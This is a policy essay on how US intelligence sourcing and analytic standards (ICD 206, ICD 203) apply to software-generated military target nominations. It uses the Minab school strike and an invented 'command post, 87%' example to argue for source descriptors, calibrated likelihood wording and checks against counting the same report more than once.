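|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of the endnote | Secret | Secret | Software proposes, a person confirms |
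| Originator | Defence human-intelligence service | Agency responsible for the record | Software |
| Identifier | Report HR-0417 | Facility record 20931 | Software |
| Title | Rocket unit headquarters | Name of the facility | Software |
| Date of issue | 14 March | None | Software for item 1; a person for item 4 |
| Page | 2 | Not applicable | Software, if it recorded the passage used |
| Classification of the information used | Secret | Confidential | Software, if the passage has its own marking |
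| Classification of the whole source | Secret | Secret | Software |
| Source descriptor | Below | Below | A person writes it; software can copy it |

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the human source heard about the command post from a shopkeeper. The descriptor for item 1 might then read:

"The source has reported four times in two years. Three reports proved correct, and nobody could check the fourth. He has not been inside the building. He heard about the command post from a shopkeeper across the road, whose reliability is unknown."

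Software could compile the first two sentences from the collecting service's files, if the service kept those files in a usable form and shared them. The third sentence matters most here, and only the officer who questioned the source could have supplied it. Once he has written it, software can copy it without loss.

The descriptor for item 4 might read:

"This record has no date and no stated source. (The analyst added this note because the record has no descriptor. Nobody has confirmed the building's present use, and the listing may have the same origin as item 1.)"

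Software could write the first sentence, since a program can detect an empty field. The rest must be written by someone who has looked for newer information and compared the two items. The analyst put the addition in brackets and gave a reason for it because it did not come from the source.

The date field for item 4 could easily be wrong. When the date of an online posting is unknown, ODNI allows analysts to give the date they read it. If software applied that rule to databases, it would fill the field with the date of its own query, and a ten-year-old entry would look like the newest evidence in the nomination. The field should stay visibly empty until somebody finds the entry's date.

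A date in the record can also mislead. The US targeting database has a "Date of Last Information" field, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as the date someone created or revised the remark. An analyst who corrected a spelling mistake in 2026 would put a 2026 date on information from 2013. ICD 206 handles this better because it calls for a descriptor whenever the information and the document differ much in age.

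### Old information and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, US forces struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, and Amnesty International counted 156. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) cites two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, who said that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and base as one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Two sources also told Reuters that officials appeared to have used old intelligence (*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated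 targeting data*).

An entry like item 4 could cause this kind of mistake. A descriptor stating the age of the information would have given a reviewer a reason to ask for a recent image, which would have shown the fence. Later reporting suggests that a written warning may not be enough. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays a CNN report of July 2026, describes targeting systems that already flagged some Iranian records as outdated. According to CNN's unnamed sources, senior commanders approved strikes anyway because they were in a hurry to build target lists.

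The same report describes a separate failure, in which an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed, but the note stayed in another intelligence tool and never entered the database behind the strike list. Joint Chiefs procedure called for a developer who found a discrepancy in the database to send a change request to the centre responsible for the record. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds, citing the CNN report, that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unchecked.

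Citation rules could have helped with the missing note if the software had searched both tools and shown the note to the reviewer, but they could not have stopped a commander who saw the warning and went ahead. Both accounts depend on CNN's sources, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by July 2026, so it is uncertain how much each failure contributed.

### Descriptors compared with Admiralty grades

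A reviewer can quickly see from a C3 grade that the human source's report is weaker than one graded B2. He can also sort a long list by grade or exclude reports below a certain grade. The descriptor lets him decide what to do about the weakness. Once he knows that the source was repeating what a shopkeeper said, he can ask whether anyone who has been inside the building has reported on it, or whether a camera could watch the entrance. Unlike a grade alone, the endnote also lets him retrieve the report and read it.

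A reviewer would need roughly a minute to read five descriptors of about 40 words each. That would leave six of the seven minutes estimated earlier for each nomination, and opening the original reports and watching the video would use up the rest.

Writing the descriptors is the larger burden. If a system produced 5,000 nominations a day with five evidence items each, and each descriptor took two minutes to write, the work would take over 800 hours a day, or about seventy people on twelve-hour shifts. Copying existing descriptors would reduce this greatly, especially for human reports. But which factors matter depends on the judgment the source supports, so a descriptor written for one purpose can omit what the next reader needs. A collector reporting on troop movements might not have mentioned that the source had never been inside a particular building.

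People may also skip writing source descriptors. In the Army's 1968 exercise, most reports lacked even a two-character grade. Hurried analysts could also use stock phrases, and a reviewer would learn little more from a phrase such as "a source with good access and an established record" than from a grade of B.

Free text also makes omissions harder to notice. An Admiralty grade has two places to fill, so a reader notices if one is empty, but an analyst writing a descriptor chooses which factors to mention. If he does not mention deception, the reader cannot tell whether he found no sign of it or never considered it. The wording can also be vague, and readers who disagree over what "fairly reliable" means as a grade would probably disagree over it in a sentence too.

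Grades are much easier than descriptors for software to use in calculations, but a human reviewer would probably do best with both. A collector could put C3 at the start of the descriptor with almost no extra work, and the sentences after it would explain the C. The directive also directs agencies to develop a way for readers with the right digital credentials to open cited material directly. With such links, a reviewer could scan the grades, read the descriptors that worried him, and open only one or two sources.

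### Whether a target nomination is covered

ICD 206 defines its terms broadly enough that it might cover machine target nominations. A source can be a person, document, data record, database or even a tweet, so all five items in the invented nomination qualify as sources. A "disseminated analytic product" can be a database, compilation, graphic or interactive publication, and a ranked list of nominations on a screen resembles several of these. ODNI also made special provision for time-sensitive and unit-level military operations, which suggests it expected some covered products to reach people in combat.

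ODNI's later directive ICD 208, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), is worded even more broadly. It requires proper sourcing under ICD 206 for "all analytic products", including graphics and multimedia intended for customers outside the agency that made them.

The conditions attached to these definitions suggest that machine nominations fall outside ICD 206. An intelligence agency's analytic component must create the product, the agency must review or validate it, and it must go to users outside the agency. Nominations in Maven Smart System come from software that military commands operate, and the combatant commands are not intelligence agencies. A nomination that a command's own staff generate and review therefore never passes through an intelligence agency. ICD 208 has the same limit because it binds the same agencies.

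ICD 206 also applies only to types of product that convey analytic assessments based predominantly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Three of the five items in the invented nomination are reports, so ICD 206 might cover it. It probably would not cover a nomination based on drone detections alone, although the reviewer would need to know about the sources just as much.

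Finally, the directive covers only the types of product that agencies designate, in consultation with ODNI, for a central list. An agency can request an exemption for a listed type if it expects mission-critical circumstances to consistently prevent compliance. Given these limits, a nomination generated in a command's software is almost certainly outside the directive. Nominations that the Defense Intelligence Agency compiled and sent to a command could fall within it, but only if that type of product was on the list.

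ICD 206 is more likely to cover the material that goes into a nomination than the nomination itself. The main targeting database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency manages, holds what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call finished intelligence, so it fits ODNI's definition of a product better than a nomination does. If the database is on the list, an entry like item 4 should have its own citations, and the missing date and source are faults in the entry before any software processes it. A finished assessment should also have citations, but even when its endnotes are complete, software can extract a claim and leave them behind without anyone breaking the directive.

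Military rules fill part of the gap. The Joint Chiefs require the intelligence agencies and the joint force to share responsibility for documenting every source used in a target folder, whether or not the folder is on ODNI's list. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* (2016) points out that the Joint Chiefs' standards do not apply to lethal operations by the CIA. The standards also do not clearly apply to a nomination that software shows to an operator before anyone has opened a folder.

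### Thirty days to supply the sources

ODNI lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing if including it beforehand is not feasible. The agency must then reissue the product with all the sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The directive's examples are urgent requirements in a crisis and time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, which would cover much wartime targeting.

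The exception makes sense for many kinds of analysis. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites Sherman Kent, a veteran of America's wartime intelligence service, for the view that analysis which arrives too late is useless. A minister who reads an unsourced assessment of a foreign government and learns three weeks later that it relied on one doubtful informant can change his policy, but a commander cannot reverse a strike. The reviewer of the invented nomination needs to know that item 4 has no date before he approves the nomination. Learning it a month later can only help to explain what went wrong.

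At the White House's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, US forces in the campaign against Iran would have struck about 10,000 targets before the 30-day deadline for sourcing the first day's strikes. On 11 March, eleven days after the Minab strike, news organisations reported that old data had probably caused it. An agency using the full 30 days would still have had until the end of March to identify its sources.

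Late sourcing would still help investigators, and it could also protect other people if it came soon enough. If sources supplied on the third day showed that a group of targets depended on records of the same age, a commander could suspend the rest of the group. But forces work through their lists quickly, so each day's delay leaves fewer targets to suspend.

Software also makes much of the delay unnecessary. A program usually has a source's originator, identifier and date when it retrieves the source, and only the descriptors and the summary statement need a person's time. ODNI does not require agencies to include sourcing they already have in the first version. A better rule for target nominations would require the originator, identifier and date immediately, with a visible note wherever a descriptor is missing. The reviewer could then hold back a nomination whose main source nobody had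 described.

### Classified sources

Descriptors can expose people. An enemy who obtained the descriptor for item 1 could ask which of the shopkeeper's acquaintances had been talking. ICD 206 therefore allows analysts to modify sourcing in versions with a lower classification, or to remove it if necessary, and requires them to remove it before public release. A less sensitive version of the descriptor might mention only "a source with indirect access". The reviewer could still tell from this that the source did not see the command post, which is what he most needs to know.

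Analysts may also leave out fields to keep an endnote's classification no higher than that of the main text, provided an authorised reader can still find the source. The endnote can consist of the identifier alone if it comes from the agencies' common numbering system, because those numbers are unclassified. Software could therefore keep an identifier attached to every item of evidence, even on a screen that allied officers use. A reviewer without access to the system behind the number would know that a source existed but nothing about its quality.

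Targeting staff have a further reason to remove detail. The Joint Chiefs base a target document's classification on the level needed to protect its sources, and urge producers to keep it low so that allies can use the document. ICD 208 recommends using the least classified report when several contain similar information of similar credibility. This can conflict with the preference for the most original source. In the invented nomination, the partner service's report might have a lower classification than the human source's report. An analyst could then cite the partner in the version for allies and the human source in the version for US staff. Officers comparing the two versions might believe they had two sources for the command post, when both reports came from the same source.

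ICD 208 requires a less classified version to be consistent with the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and expressions of probability. A reviewer using that version would therefore see the same conclusion, stated with the same confidence, but might not see the reasons to doubt it.

### Sources that disappear

Some sources do not last, such as internet posts, phone calls between analysts and chat sessions. If an analyst cites one, ICD 206 requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least one year. Automated targeting adds many more such sources. A video feed may be overwritten, a track changes with each new sensor reading, and a detector score may exist only until the next frame. Unless the software saves the frame, the time and the score, nobody can later check what the reviewer saw.

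One year may be too short. Airwars published its account of the 2019 strike in Barisha more than six years later, long after the minimum period would have ended and an agency could have deleted its records. The rule may be even weaker for products with a stated period of validity. Agencies must keep the sources for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. ODNI's example is the National Intelligence Estimate, which can look years ahead. Read literally, the rule would also let an agency delete the sources for a nomination valid for three days as soon as it expired, though ODNI presumably did not intend this.

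The Joint Chiefs' rule that developers keep drone video in the target folder is stricter, but it protects the evidence only for targets that have a folder. When software generates a nomination and an operator accepts it within minutes, the evidence survives only if the software's designers built it to save the evidence.

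## Likelihood, confidence and judgment under ICD 203

Citations and descriptors let a reviewer see what a judgment depends on, but the reviewer also needs to know how likely the judgment is to be right and how easily one new report could overturn it. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), the current text of ICD 203, covers both points. Like ICD 206, it binds the US intelligence agencies, so it probably does not cover a nomination that a military command generates in its own software. It is still the most detailed official guide to stating an uncertain judgment so that a reader can question it.

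### Origin and the nine standards

ICD 203 followed two intelligence failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the faulty October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recounts that the act required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective and free of political influence, drew on all available sources, and followed proper analytic methods. ODNI issued the first version of the directive in June 2007 and replaced it in January 2015.

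Four of its five general standards repeat the act's requirements on objectivity, politics, timeliness and sources. The fifth consists of nine "tradecraft standards", under which analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain uncertainty
3. distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
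5. show why the analysis matters to its reader
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain any change from earlier judgments
8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where it helps

All nine of ICD 203's analytic tradecraft standards have some bearing on a target nomination. For example, if a building's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 overnight, an analyst following the seventh standard would have to explain what had changed. The first four matter most to a reviewer because they determine whether he can see the weaknesses in the evidence.

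### Describing sources and methods

ICD 203 relies on the descriptors and summary statements of ICD 206 to describe sources, and adds that analysts should describe their methods. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst who wrote his paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, thinks the wording on methods is broad enough to cover a note on an AI tool's role. For item 3 of the invented nomination, the analyst would note that a program identified the launcher and whether a person had checked the video.

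McMahon also sees a limit, since analysts may not know that a tool helped produce the findings they use. In the invented nomination, somebody might have created the undated database entry years ago from an image that a program had labelled. An analyst who did not know this could describe the entry honestly without mentioning the program.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

ODNI requires analysts to explain two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the probability that an event occurs or a claim is true, for example that a building is a command post. Analytic confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. It depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning from them to the conclusion, and the analyst's understanding of the subject.

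Analysts must express likelihood in one of two sets of words, which share the same percentages.

| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
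| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of likelihood terms. If they mix the two, they must include a note that both sets mean the same thing. The probability bands vary in width, and neighbouring bands share a boundary, so an analyst who puts the probability at exactly 80% could write either "likely" or "very likely". The scale has no term for 0% or 100%.

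ODNI provides no such scale for confidence. It gives "high confidence" as an example but does not list the levels or define the evidence each requires. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything else about the invented nomination and still disagree over whether their confidence was low or moderate.

Two judgments can have the same likelihood but different confidence. Suppose an analyst gives two buildings a 70% chance each of being command posts. For one, he has a single second-hand report. For the other, he has months of intercepts and several informants, who disagree about whether the unit has recently moved out. His confidence is lower for the first building, and its 70% is less stable. One report from somebody who had been inside could raise it to 95% or cut it to 10%. A reviewer with time would do well to ask for such a report before deciding.

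The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have moderate confidence that the building is very likely a command post." A reader could take "moderate" as a correction to "very likely", or remember only one of the two. The analyst must write one sentence on how likely the judgment is and another on how good the evidence is. Because the rule applies to sentences, it may not cover a screen that shows only a label and a number.

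### Three readings of "87%"

If a reviewer saw "Command post, 87%" on a screen, he could reasonably understand the number in three ways.

| Reading | What the number would describe | How an analyst might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The chance that the building is a command post | "The building is very likely a command post." |
| Analytic confidence | The strength of the evidence and reasoning | "Confidence in this judgment is high." |
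| Detector score | The program's output for one object in the drone video | "A program marked a vehicle near the building as a launcher, with a score of 0.87." |

In the invented nomination, only the last is correct. The number came from the program that found the launcher and has no direct connection to the building's function. The mistake is easy to make because engineers often call a detector's output a "confidence score". Analysts use "confidence" for the strength of a whole body of evidence, and in everyday speech "87% confident" means a probability.

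Suppose the score was calibrated, so that 87% of detections with this score really were launchers. Suppose also that, ignoring the other evidence, a building with a launcher nearby has a 40% chance of being a command post, and one without has a 25% chance. The chance that this building is a command post would then be 0.87 × 0.40 + 0.13 × 0.25, or about 38%. On the ICD 203 scale, that is "unlikely", although the launcher score of 87% falls in the "very likely" range. The 40% and 25% are invented, but somebody has to supply figures like them to get from a launcher score to a probability that the building is a command post.

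Reading the score as analytic confidence could do just as much harm. A reviewer who thought the system had rated its evidence at 87% would have little reason to check that evidence.

### Information, assumptions and judgments

ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must word their products so that readers can tell both apart from the underlying intelligence information. When an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

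In the invented nomination, the information is that a receiver placed a certain phone at the building. The assumption is that the commander was carrying the phone, since he may have lent it to his driver. The judgment is that he was there to command his unit. A map label such as "command post" merges all three, which hides the assumption from a reviewer who might otherwise challenge it.

McMahon uses the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy to show what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet this standard. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. The tool should list those actions and cite the team's report. If it then suggests that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should mark this as an interpretation and cite a source on what evading surveillance looks like. If a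 later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

The same test is useful for targeting software. "Three vehicles arrived after midnight" is information, while "command activity" is an interpretation. The label "launcher vehicle" is an interpretation too, although it looks like raw data.

### An innocent explanation

Analysts should also identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is high or an unlikely event could have serious consequences. Both conditions apply to an attack on a building in a town. McMahon adds that an AI tool should explain why an alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment, and whether the alternative's weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis.

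For the invented nomination, a good alternative explanation is that the building is a block of flats where the commander's family lives. His phone would appear there whenever he went home. A launcher crew might have stopped in the street while he was inside. The shopkeeper might have seen officers coming and going and decided that the building was a headquarters, and the human source could have repeated this in good faith. The partner service's report would add nothing, and the database entry could date from an earlier military use. This explanation accounts for all five items and requires only that the shopkeeper was wrong.

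An analyst who writes the alternative down can also work out how to test it. More intercepts of the commander's phone would not help much, because they are likely under either explanation. Detecting several other officers' phones at the building during working hours would favour the command post, while seeing laundry on the balconies and children leaving in the morning would favour the flats. ODNI asks analysts to name such indicators, and a reviewer could use them to request another drone pass.

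### The nomination rewritten

With these rules, the screen's "Command post, 87%" might become:

> **Judgment.** The building is likely (55–80%) a command post of the rocket unit. **Confidence.** Confidence in this judgment is low. Only one human source directly supports it, and he heard it from a shopkeeper. An undated database entry lists the building as in military use. **Information.** An intercept placed the commander's phone at the building. A program marked a nearby vehicle in drone video as a launcher, with a detector score of 0.87, but no analyst has checked the video. A partner service also reports a command post but has not said where it got the information, so its report carries no weight here. **Assumptions.** The commander was carrying the phone, its estimated position is accurate to one building, and the database entry describes the building's present use. If the phone was next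 door or the entry is out of date, the likelihood falls to roughly even or lower. **Alternative.** The building may instead be a block of flats where the commander's family lives. This is unlikely (20–45%) but would explain all the evidence. **What would change the judgment.** Several other officers' phones at the building would raise the likelihood. Signs of families living there would lower it.

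A reviewer could read this in about a minute. "Likely" is one analyst's opinion, and another might defend "roughly even chance" on the same evidence, because ODNI prescribes words for expressing probabilities but no method for estimating them. Even so, the reviewer would learn that there may be families in the building, which he could not have learned from the original entry.

He can also see how likely he is to be wrong. If "likely" is right, there is a 20–45% chance that the building is not a command post. With "very likely", the chance would be 5–20%. A commander might accept a 5–20% risk but refuse a 20–45% one.

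### Do raters agree on whether a product meets the standards?

The rewritten nomination is useful only if people can tell a good one from a bad one. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested this for intelligence reports with 15 raters, all of whom had or were studying for a postgraduate research degree in the humanities and had experience of marking essays. They scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using the detailed rating scale that ODNI's own evaluators use, without the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgments, which did not suit one-off problems. The raters had two hours of training, in which they scored sample reports and resolved their disagreements, and then worked separately over four days.

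The researchers measured agreement on the total scores with an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, conventionally considered poor. The average of three raters reached 0.61, just good enough, and the average of 15 reached 0.90. The standard on visual information caused much of the low reliability. Without it, three raters reached 0.76, almost as high as six raters using the full scale.

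ODNI uses several assessors to evaluate each product, so the result supports its procedure better than it supports relying on a single reviewer. If three people each had to read all 5,000 daily nominations in the earlier example, each reader would have under two and a half minutes per nomination instead of seven. A target reviewer has a simpler task than the raters, because he accepts or rejects a nomination and doesn't have to score its reasoning on eight scales, but how much this would improve agreement is unknown.

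The raters' comments are at least as relevant to software as the numbers. The raters complained of "box-ticking", because reports earned marks for having headings and separate sections even if the contents were weak. Some also felt that they had to penalise a report more for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all. A program could easily print "Assumptions" and "Alternative" above stock phrases on every nomination, and a hurried reviewer might take the headings as a sign of careful analysis.

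The study is limited because its raters were new to the standards and each problem, unlike real intelligence problems, contained all the information needed to solve it. As *Better Together* acknowledges, agreement is not the same as accuracy, and the experiment did not test whether the highest-scoring reports reached the right conclusions. Marcoci and colleagues cite other scholars who had already doubted that complying with the standards improves estimates, or had argued that the standards add nothing to existing practice.

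### Words and numbers for probability

In the most relevant experiment on the likelihood scale, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from published US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, and a third could see the percentages by moving the mouse over the word. The fourth saw the percentages in brackets after the word. All then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the word was meant to convey.

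The researchers scored the overlap between each reader's range and the official one. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, would score 53%, because that range and the official 5–20% share 10 points out of a combined 19.

| What readers saw | Average overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Average overlap (Mandel and Irwin) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% |
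| Percentages on mouse-over | 40% | 60% |
| Percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The second column of scores comes from Mandel and Irwin's *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). They objected that the original score penalised precision. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, although that whole range was inside the official band. They instead measured how much of a reader's range fell inside the official band, and left out answers whose lowest estimate was above the highest. All the scores rose, but brackets still scored far higher than the alternatives.

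The link and the mouse-over failed mainly because people did not use them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and 46% of those with the mouse-over said they had used it, although the instructions mentioned it. Targeting software often hides detail behind an icon to keep the map clear, and these results suggest that about half of its users might never look at it. Professional targeters may be more diligent than volunteers in an online survey, but they also have less time.

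Readers did worst with "unlikely", and their best estimates varied more for the two negative terms than for "likely" and "very likely". This is a particular problem for nominations, because the innocent explanation will often be the one labelled "unlikely". A reviewer who takes "unlikely" to mean 10% would treat the block of flats very differently from one who takes it to mean 40%. If a display has room for only one percentage, there is a good case for putting it beside the innocent explanation.

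Mandel and Irwin nevertheless hesitate to recommend adding the numerical ranges in brackets. A reviewer who reads "likely (55–80%)" may think the analyst worked out that range for this building, when it only defines the word. The analyst might have had 75–85% in mind, which straddles two bands. They suggest that agencies could drop the words and give only the analyst's own numerical range, citing Mandeep Dhami and Mandel's 2020 article "Words or numbers?" and Jeffrey Friedman's 2019 book *War and Chance*. Mandel and Irwin later tested NATO's probability scale with 1,202 people, whose interpretations matched the intended meaning better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

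Many analysts resist numerical probabilities because they look more scientific than the judgment behind them. The concern is reasonable, especially on a screen that already contains detector scores. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews research showing that people's intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be overconfident. Intelligence analysts may err in the other direction, as Mandel and Irwin cite studies that found analysts' forecasts substantially underconfident. Numbers at least make both errors measurable, whereas nobody can check a "likely" whose meaning varies between readers.

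Wintle and colleagues describe how Alan Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit add numbers out of ten to its verbal probabilities from 2004 to 2011, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members objected at first but grew used to it, and Barnes reported that they paid more attention to their estimates. For the invented nomination, the safest wording may be "likely, about 65%, and the analyst would not be surprised by anything from 45% to 80%". This is longer than a band in brackets, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a definition or a detector score.

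### The case for changing the standards

Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. He calls the seven bands "restrictive and cumbersome" and proposes four. He argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that a customer who knows something is likely seldom needs to know whether it is very likely.

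If his estimate is right, low use is a serious problem, but the argument about precision is weaker. Only the two outermost bands are as narrow as five points, and "likely" covers 25. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of intelligence-like events can reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, although people left to themselves use only five or six verbal terms. This suggests that numbers would work better than a shorter list of words. A strike on a target rated "likely" can carry several times the risk of hitting the wrong building as a strike on one rated "very likely".

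A separate opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, published by May 2026, objects that the standards suit long written reports, while commanders increasingly rely on dashboards and AI tools. It warns that very good visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. A sharp satellite image with a red icon on a building can do this. The piece proposes keeping the core principles and building uncertainty and confidence into the displays, for example through overlays and pop-ups. The experiments above suggest that pop-ups would be the wrong choice.

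The criticism is only partly right about ICD 203. The ninth standard mentions interactive displays, and ODNI says that analytic content in visual form should meet the other standards too. A red icon that means "command post" is therefore a judgment that needs a likelihood. But ODNI gives no guidance on how to attach one to an icon. Marcoci's raters also agreed least on the visual information standard, though the reports they rated were mostly text.

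Others doubt that better rules would be enough. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2026) argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily read output can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a problem deeply and to hold back when they are unsure. A targeting system that counts accepted nominations would be an extreme case, because an analyst who writes "low confidence" slows everybody down.

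### The case for keeping them

War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues for using the ICD 203 standards in Army units as well as in national agencies, because analysts under battlefield pressure tend to fall back on familiar patterns. According to an Army War College report it cites, a bias towards expecting a hierarchical, Soviet-style enemy made it harder for the United States to recognise the growing insurgency in Iraq after 2003. Similarly, an analyst who expects a rocket unit to have a fixed headquarters in a town may mistake a block of flats for one.

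A dispute at the CIA shows both the value and the weakness of the standards. In February 2026 the agency withdrew or revised 19 reports, saying it wanted to remove bias and restore objectivity. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer who read the three reports the CIA published found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy. The standards gave him specific things to check, which an unexplained score would not. They did not settle the dispute, which is unsurprising because Marcoci's trained raters often scored the same report differently.

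McMahon proposes amending the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He would also set up a standing group to study how AI affects the standards. His amendment is sensible for an analyst writing a report with a chatbot's help, but it applies only if there is an analyst. When fusion software produces a nomination without one, the reviewer is the first person who could exercise that judgment, and would need to see the assumptions and alternatives to do so.

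### Whether ODNI has revised the directive

ODNI appears to have made only two small changes to ICD 203 since 2015. The first put ODNI's analytic ombudsman, who handles complaints about bias and political pressure, at the head of a network of ombudsmen across the agencies. The signature page dates this change to January 2022, but the text cites a memorandum from August 2022, and McMahon dates the change to December 2022. The second requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence agencies' public website, lists a June 2023 revision that is probably this one. Neither change concerns the likelihood scale, confidence levels or software.

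No later revision has been found. ODNI still listed ICD 203 in April 2026, alongside a separate directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505. In July 2026 the unofficial list by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still dated ICD 203 January 2015, but it omits both small changes.

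## Independent confirmation and repeated reports

The analyst who rewrote the invented nomination gave the partner service's report no weight because the partner had not disclosed where it got the information. That was the right decision, since the partner's report repeats what the human source reported. If the partner had used its own informant, its report would have been among the best evidence in the record. The two cases look the same on a screen, and a program that combines evidence by formula will give a repeated report the same weight as an independent one unless something in the record prevents it.

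### What independence means

Two reports are independent, given the truth of the matter, if learning one gives a reader no information about errors in the other. The definition includes "given the truth" because accurate reports agree even when they are independent. If a building is a command post, two honest informants who have been inside will both call it one, and their agreement does not suggest that either copied the other. If the building is not a command post, and one informant's wrong report that it is makes it more likely that the other has made the same mistake, the reports are not independent.

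With H for the claim and R1 and R2 for the reports, independence requires that P(R1 and R2 | H) = P(R1 | H) × P(R2 | H) and the same equation holds when H is false. Software can then combine the reports by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Counting one report twice

If ten of 100 buildings like the one in the nomination are command posts, the starting probability is 10%. If the human source would report four of those ten and wrongly report nine of the other 90, he is four times as likely to report a building that is a command post (40%) as one that is not (10%). Four of his 13 reports would be correct, so his report raises the probability that the building is a command post from 10% to 31%.

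If the partner service had an independent informant who was just as good, he would also report 40% of the four command posts and 10% of the nine other buildings, an average of 1.6 command posts and 0.9 other buildings. A building that both men report would then have a 64% probability of being a command post (1.6 out of 2.5).

If the partner only passes on what the human source reported, all 13 buildings have two reports, and four are still command posts. The probability is still 31%, but a program that multiplies the two ratios will calculate 64%. If the undated database entry also came from the human source's report and the program counts that too, it will calculate 88%. Counting the same report up to three times thus raises the calculated probability from "unlikely" to "likely" and then to "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale. These figures cover only his report, while the "likely" in the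 rewritten nomination also took account of the phone and the launcher.

A partner's decision to pass on a report can itself be evidence, if the partner has checked the report against its own knowledge of the subject and holds back reports it disbelieves. If it would forward 90% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones, its copy would raise the probability that the report is true only from 31% to 40%.

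### Copies, common origins and shared errors

Item 5 is a copy of item 1. A copy may have a new serial number, a later date and another service's name at the top, but it contains every mistake in the original. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when a copy returns by another route and readers take it for confirmation.

Two separately collected reports can also go back to one origin. Suppose a second informant, who has never met the first, also heard about the command post from the shopkeeper. Both informants are honest, and their reports make it more certain that the shopkeeper tells this story. But if he mistook visitors to a block of flats for a headquarters staff, both reports are wrong.

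Detection programs can make the same mistakes without exchanging any data. Suppose two programs each mark every launcher they see, but also wrongly mark one in ten of the other trucks. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly mark only one in a hundred of those trucks, and a double detection would be strong evidence of a launcher. But if a tenth of the other trucks are crane trucks and both programs mistake them for launchers, perhaps because both were trained on the same images, then both will wrongly mark the same one in ten, and the second detection will add no evidence.

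Items of different kinds can also share a cause of error. If the commander's family lives in the building, that accounts for both the phone and the shopkeeper's story. If the building is not a command post, learning about the phone makes the shopkeeper's mistake more likely, so the intercept and the human report are not independent. An analyst can deal with this by comparing the command post with a block of flats where the family lives, instead of with everything else the building might be. The phone fits both explanations, so it does not help decide between them.

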